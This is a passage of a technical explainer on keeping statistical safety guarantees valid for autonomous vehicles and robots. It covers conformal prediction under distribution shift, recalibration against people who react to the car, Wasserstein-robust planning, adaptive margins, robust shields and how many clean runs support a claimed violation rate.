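After a large error, acting on the measured position helps, but the error band computed in advance then no longer automatically applies. The proofs therefore require other assumptions. The proof for restarts requires symmetric noise with a single peak, the one for recovery by least slack requires that no further disturbances occur, the one for stretched constraints requires inputs that can exceed their limits, and the one for the backup controller requires bounded, nearly Gaussian errors.

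An engineer can avoid part of this drawback if the error band covers a whole run, like the conformal bands of Vogel and colleagues. Suppose the layer uses indirect feedback while the error is inside the band and switches to a recovery procedure once the error leaves it. In at least 98% of runs the error never leaves the band, so the 98% guarantee holds whatever the recovery procedure does in the other runs. The engineer can then choose the procedure that best brings the car back, even if no theorem covers it under heavy-tailed noise.

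This reasoning doesn't apply to a guarantee that holds for each step separately. A run in which the error leaves the band and returns still counts towards the probability at later steps, so a poor recovery could bring that probability below the promised level. The combination follows from the definition of a whole-run band, but none of the experiments described here tests it.

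## What can invalidate the guarantee in use, and how would one notice?

A band that contained the error in 98% of recorded runs protects the car only while new errors come from the same process as the recorded ones. A new policy or the safety layer itself can change that process.

### Where the coverage proof breaks

Suppose an engineer sets the band to the largest error in 49 runs with a cautious human driver, then lets a learned policy drive the car. The conformal proof of a 2% risk relies on the assumption that the next run is no more likely than the others to contain the largest error. If the policy drives faster and errors grow with speed, that assumption fails and the 2% guarantee no longer holds.

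The policy may also visit states that the records barely cover. If the sideways pushes there are twice as large, the Gaussian 98% band of ±0.27 m contains the error only about three quarters of the time. This may not show up in the statistical model's uncertainty estimates. Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian linear regression, which the 2019 safety layer uses to build its mismatch set, is overconfident when its assumed form is wrong. The layer also changes how the car drives, and cyclists and other drivers react to what the car does. Records made without the layer contain none of its sudden corrections, and a policy that trains with it may learn to drive closer to the limits.

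The linear safety layer avoids part of this problem because, under its assumptions, the policy can't influence the car's own error, though it can still influence a cyclist. Yang, Lee and Han (2025), in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, explicitly make the common assumption that obstacles don't react to the machine, which they say "prevents distribution shift and retains conformal coverage". Traffic changes even without such reactions, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists density, visibility and social norms among the causes.

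### Calibrating against people who react

Suppose a cyclist swerves more when the car passes closer. If the planner keeps an extra margin of $r$ metres around the forecast, the margin that would cover 98% of the cyclist's errors is

$$T(r) = 1.2 - 0.5\,r.$$

An engineer who collects records while the car keeps no margin finds that it needs 1.2 m. Once the car keeps that distance, the cyclist swerves less and 0.6 m would be enough. Recalibrating to 0.6 m brings the car closer, so the cyclist swerves more and the car needs 0.9 m. Further rounds give 0.75 m and 0.825 m and settle towards 0.8 m, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. If the cyclist reacts more strongly, so that a car keeping margin $r$ needs $T(r) = 2 - 1.5r$, the right margin is still 0.8 m, but recalibration moves away from that value. Starting at 0.9 m, it gives 0.65 m, then about 1.03 m and 0.46 m.

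Two papers from November 2025 study this loop. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes each round of calibration as a map from one distribution of trajectories to the next. One constant limits how far a shift in the trajectories can move the conformal margin, and another limits how far a change in the margin can shift the trajectories. If their product is below one, the rounds converge to a single fixed point, as they did with the factor of 0.5 above. The coverage guarantee applies only at the fixed point. The second constant requires the planner to respond smoothly to changes in the margin, and it doesn't if a slightly wider margin makes the car pass behind someone instead of in front.

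Binny and Dixit simulated cars crossing a circular area, with a neural network forecasting the other cars' paths. Only one car used a margin in the two-car test, while all three did in the three-car test. A miss means a car left its predicted region, and success means reaching the goal in time without a collision.

| Method | Two cars: misses (target 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three cars: misses (target 10%) | Collisions | Success |
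|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Four rounds | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Four rounds, retraining the forecaster each time | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two cars and far too optimistic with three, so an engineer can't assume that the shift is in the safe direction. The intermediate rounds of recalibration were also risky. With two cars and no retraining, no runs ended in a collision with the first margin, but 6.5% did after the second round. With three cars, the margins seemed to settle after four rounds and then began to move again, which Binny and Dixit take as a sign of an unstable fixed point. They damp the updates by averaging each new margin with the old one, but the amount of damping needs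 tuning.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee after every update. They start from a margin $r$ that they assume to be safe, such as a very large one. After a batch of runs, they measure the margin $q$ that the present plan needs and add the most that the next plan could change it:

$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r|.$$

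The constant $\kappa$ combines how strongly the plan depends on the margin with how strongly other people react to the plan. When $q$ is below $r$, the smallest solution is $(q+\kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. For the first cyclist, $\kappa$ is 0.5, the starting margin $r$ is 2 m, and the margin $q$ that would be enough based on the records is 0.2 m. Plain recalibration would cut the margin to 0.2 m, but the cyclist would then need 1.1 m. The rule gives 0.8 m, which is exactly what the cyclist needs at that margin.

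In their first simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the forecast ignored this reaction. The margin settled at about 0.78 and kept the required 90% coverage throughout. Under plain recalibration, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early rounds. These misses are not necessarily dangerous, because the pedestrian leaves the predicted region by moving away from the car.

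The second simulation put a safety filter around a learned policy for a drone flying among five others. The margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m, and the policy's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. There were no collisions, but the simpler rules had none either, because the other drones had learned to avoid them. The test also used $\kappa = 0.6$, while the convergence proof requires less than 1/3. That limit comes from rounds in which the margin has to grow, when its distance from the fixed point can be multiplied by up to $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, which is 3 here. In rounds that shrink the margin, the factor is at most $2\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, or 0.75, so starting from a very large margin helped.

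The weak point is the reaction constant. For the pedestrian model in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, their general formula gives a constant of about 190 over the 50 steps, even if the car and the pedestrian never come closer than 0.8 m. Changing the car's planned velocity by 0.1 m/s would then add 19 m to the margin. They allow the constant to be estimated from data instead, but the guarantee then fails if the estimate is too low. The method also needs new records after each update. At 95% confidence and a 2% risk, their formula needs at least 3,745 runs to give a usable margin, although an exact count for independent runs would need 149. A 5% chance of an unlucky record at every update adds up to 100% over 20 updates. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar sensitivity bounds to several agents that share the calibration.

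Reweighting old runs could reduce the need for new ones. Each recorded run gets a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such quantities are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional spaces. The weights can also be extreme. If the old policy chose an action half the time and the new one chooses it 90% of the time, a 60-step run that consists only of that action gets a weight of $1.8^{60}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$, and would outweigh the rest of the record.

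### Planning for a ball of distributions

Distributionally robust planning requires the constraints to hold for every distribution close to the recorded one. The Wasserstein distance measures closeness. If two distributions are piles of sand, it is the least average distance that the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Formally,

$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X-Y\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

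where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing draws $X$ from $P$ with draws $Y$ from $Q$. The planner guards against all distributions within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the data. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) chooses the radius so that this Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with a stated confidence, which makes the ball a confidence set.

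In the running example, suppose every recorded error is within 0.40 m of the line and the road edge is 1 m away. Probability must then move at least 0.60 m to cross the edge, so with $p=1$ no distribution in the ball can have more than $\varepsilon/0.6$ beyond it. A 2% risk therefore allows a radius of at most 1.2 cm. For this car's Gaussian error, a record of $N$ independent errors is typically about $0.15/\sqrt{N}$ metres from the true distribution, so about 150 errors bring the typical distance down to 1.2 cm, and high confidence requires more. With six state variables, halving the distance takes about 64 times as many records.

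The ball includes distributions with rare large errors that do not appear in the records. Adding a 16 m error with a probability of one in 100,000 changes the distance by only 0.16 mm. But a ball with $p=1$ cannot contain a distribution whose average error size is infinite, such as the Cauchy, and a ball with $p=2$ also excludes distributions with infinite variance. The formulas for the radius usually require even thinner tails. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) relies on results for sub-Gaussian variables. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) assumes a moment condition and warns that its radius may be overly conservative.

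Separate peaks in the noise cause less trouble. *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) tests noise with two clear peaks and sets the radius by resampling the data. The error in the computed control cost fell roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) trains a model to predict the radius and calibrates it with split conformal prediction.

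A radius based on sample size accounts for sampling error in the recorded data but not for a change of policy. If a new policy shifts every error 10 cm to the right, the distance between the old and new error distributions is 0.10 m. A ball that covers this shift can only bound the risk at 17%, although every shifted error is still within 0.50 m of the line. The engineer also has to know beforehand how far the policy could shift the errors, which is the same problem as estimating the reaction constant.

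### Adjusting the margin after each miss

Adaptive conformal methods don't need to know where the shift comes from. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, multiply the size of the predicted region by a factor $\lambda$ and update it at every step:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k \exp\big(\eta\,(m_k - \alpha)\big).$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\eta$ sets how fast the region adjusts. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.5$, a miss enlarges the region by 63% and each step without a miss shrinks it by 1%, so it takes 49 such steps to undo one enlargement. Liang and colleagues prove that the long-run share of misses stays close to the target without assuming exchangeability, if a larger region always makes a miss less likely and the allowed range of $\lambda$ is wide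 enough.

The theorem covers only the average miss rate. A car that predicts correctly for 980 steps and then misses 20 times in a row at one junction has a miss rate of 2%. When there are no misses, the rule keeps shrinking the region until some occur or $\lambda$ reaches its minimum. At ten steps a second, a 2% target means a miss every five seconds on average, though a miss leads to a collision only if the car is in the way.

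A sudden change in the margin can leave the planner without a plan, just as a change of forecast can. If a miss widens the margin from 0.27 m to 0.44 m, the planned line has to stay within 0.56 m of the road's centre instead of 0.73 m. A line at 0.70 m would then be outside the limit. Liang and colleagues show their planner in a few simulated scenes and don't report miss rates.

### Shields learned with confidence bounds

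A shield built on transition probabilities can remain valid when the policy changes, because those probabilities depend only on the state and action. This requires the state to include everything else that affects what happens next. For example, if cyclists gradually learn that the car always yields, the probabilities change for the same recorded state.

The shields in Heck and colleagues need exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval calculated from samples. All the intervals together contain the true values with 95% confidence, and the shield assumes the worst values inside them. Each run starts with a budget of permitted risk. At each step, the policy outputs an action and a new budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts them if the worst-case average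 of the new budgets is no larger than the current budget and no state gets less than its own unavoidable risk.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every policy the shield admits is safe and every policy that is safe in the worst case remains available. The proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can always achieve both doesn't apply here, because the policy outputs a division of the risk budget as well as an action. In the coin-toss example with a permitted risk of 50%, the policy has to divide the budget before the toss, perhaps assigning 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, so the shield has information about the branch that the machine doesn't take. A learned policy that proposes only actions would need retraining or a separate rule for dividing the budget.

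Bounding the probability of a rare dangerous transition takes a lot of data. If the transition never occurs in $n$ samples, the 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends to about $3.7/n$, and covering 1,000 transitions at once raises this to $10.6/n$. If the transition could occur at each of 60 steps, showing that the total risk is below 2% with the wider interval takes about 32,000 samples of that state and action. No number of samples can show that a transition is impossible unless the engineer already knows which transitions are possible or how rare a possible one can be.

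The experiments used two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. With few samples, a shield that used point estimates instead of intervals often fell short of the required safety. The robust shields met the requirement, but sometimes they couldn't be built from small samples. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities. The safety rates came from 15 episodes with each of three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6.4%, so any stronger claim depends on the theorem.

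### What a reviewer can test

Good overall coverage can hide failures in rare situations, such as the left turns described earlier, so a reviewer should calculate coverage separately for each mode, road type, speed range and forecast step. In the three-car test with retraining, 71% of predictions missed overall after the first round, but the miss rate rose from 33% one step ahead to 94% ten steps ahead. If 20 groups are tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, so each group needs a stricter threshold.

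Exits from the band are a better early warning than road departures because they also occur when the car has room to spare, but detecting a change still takes time. At a true exit rate of 2%, 500 independent runs would produce 16 or more exits less than 5% of the time. At 4%, they would do so about 85% of the time. Liang and colleagues compare the whole distribution of new errors with the recorded one, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. They shuffle the errors in blocks because neighbouring errors depend on each other. The test can detect a broad change but is weak in the tail. With 100 new independent errors and a much longer record, it detects only gaps of at least about 0.14, while a rise in exits from 2% to 4% produces a gap of 0.02 at the edge of the band.

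For the tail itself, a reviewer can use the Hill estimator. Take the $k$ largest errors $X_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge X_{(k)}$ and the next one down, and calculate

$$\frac{1}{\hat a} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

For a power tail, $\hat a$ settles near the tail index as $k$ becomes a smaller share of the record, so Student's t with three degrees of freedom gives about 3. For Gaussian errors, $\hat a$ keeps rising, from about 9 for the largest 1% to about 13 for the largest 0.1%. With $k = 100$, the estimate is uncertain by about ±20%. One shove produces several large errors in a row, so the reviewer should use only the largest error from each run.

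Clusters of violations can reveal a cause that the model leaves out. If 20 violations were spread at random over 1,000 cars, they would nearly always involve 19 or 20 different cars. If they all come from five cars, a faulty sensor is more likely than bad luck. Clusters at one place or in one kind of weather are also worth investigating.

The layer's log can also reveal problems. A sudden change in how often the layer intervenes suggests that the policy or the traffic has changed. A steady rate doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, since the policy may have learned to stay just inside the limits. A policy can also cause far more violations by moving the planned line, without changing the error distribution or breaking the guarantee. When the line is 0.30 m right of centre, the car is over the right-hand edge in less than one step in a billion, compared with the 0.45% of steps calculated earlier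 for 0.70 m. The log should therefore also include the line's distance from its limit.

Every feasibility proof assumes that the solver finishes in time, but in several of the experiments above, computing a plan took longer than the time between steps. Yang and colleagues give forecasting a fixed amount of time per step. When it runs out, their planner skips or simplifies the forecasts for the obstacles it ranks as least risky. Their guarantee covers only the obstacles still in the planning problem, so the log should include the number left out. Crowded scenes take longest to solve and are where a missed deadline is most dangerous, so averaging solve times over empty roads would hide the delays that matter most.

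### How many clean runs?

If the true violation rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent runs without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A test with no violations therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

Supporting a claim of one violation in a million runs takes about three million runs without a violation, or 5,000 hours of driving at six seconds per run. One violation raises the limit to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$. Simulation can supply millions of runs, but they measure the violation rate in the simulator.

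Counting time steps instead of runs makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. An hour of clean driving contains 36,000 steps, and the rule would put the violation rate below one in 12,000 steps. But in the earlier example, 2% of cars have a faulty sensor and are always off the road, so the true rate is one step in 50, and a car chosen at random would still produce this clean record 98% of the time. All the steps come from one car, with the same sensor, tyres and weather, so they count as one observation of anything that stays fixed during the run.

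Even without such shared causes, neighbouring steps repeat much of the same information. In the running example, nine tenths of the error carries over from one step to the next. As a result, 19 steps give about as much information about the average error as one independent measurement, and a 60-step run gives about as much as three. Several runs by the same car on the same day may also share a cause, in which case a reviewer should count the cars or the days rather than the runs.

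The count of violation-free hours restarts with each new policy unless the engineer can show that the change leaves the prediction errors unchanged. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive two hours a day covers 60,000 hours a month. If the policy changes every month, violation-free driving can't show that any version's violation rate is below one in 20,000 hours, even if every hour is treated as independent.
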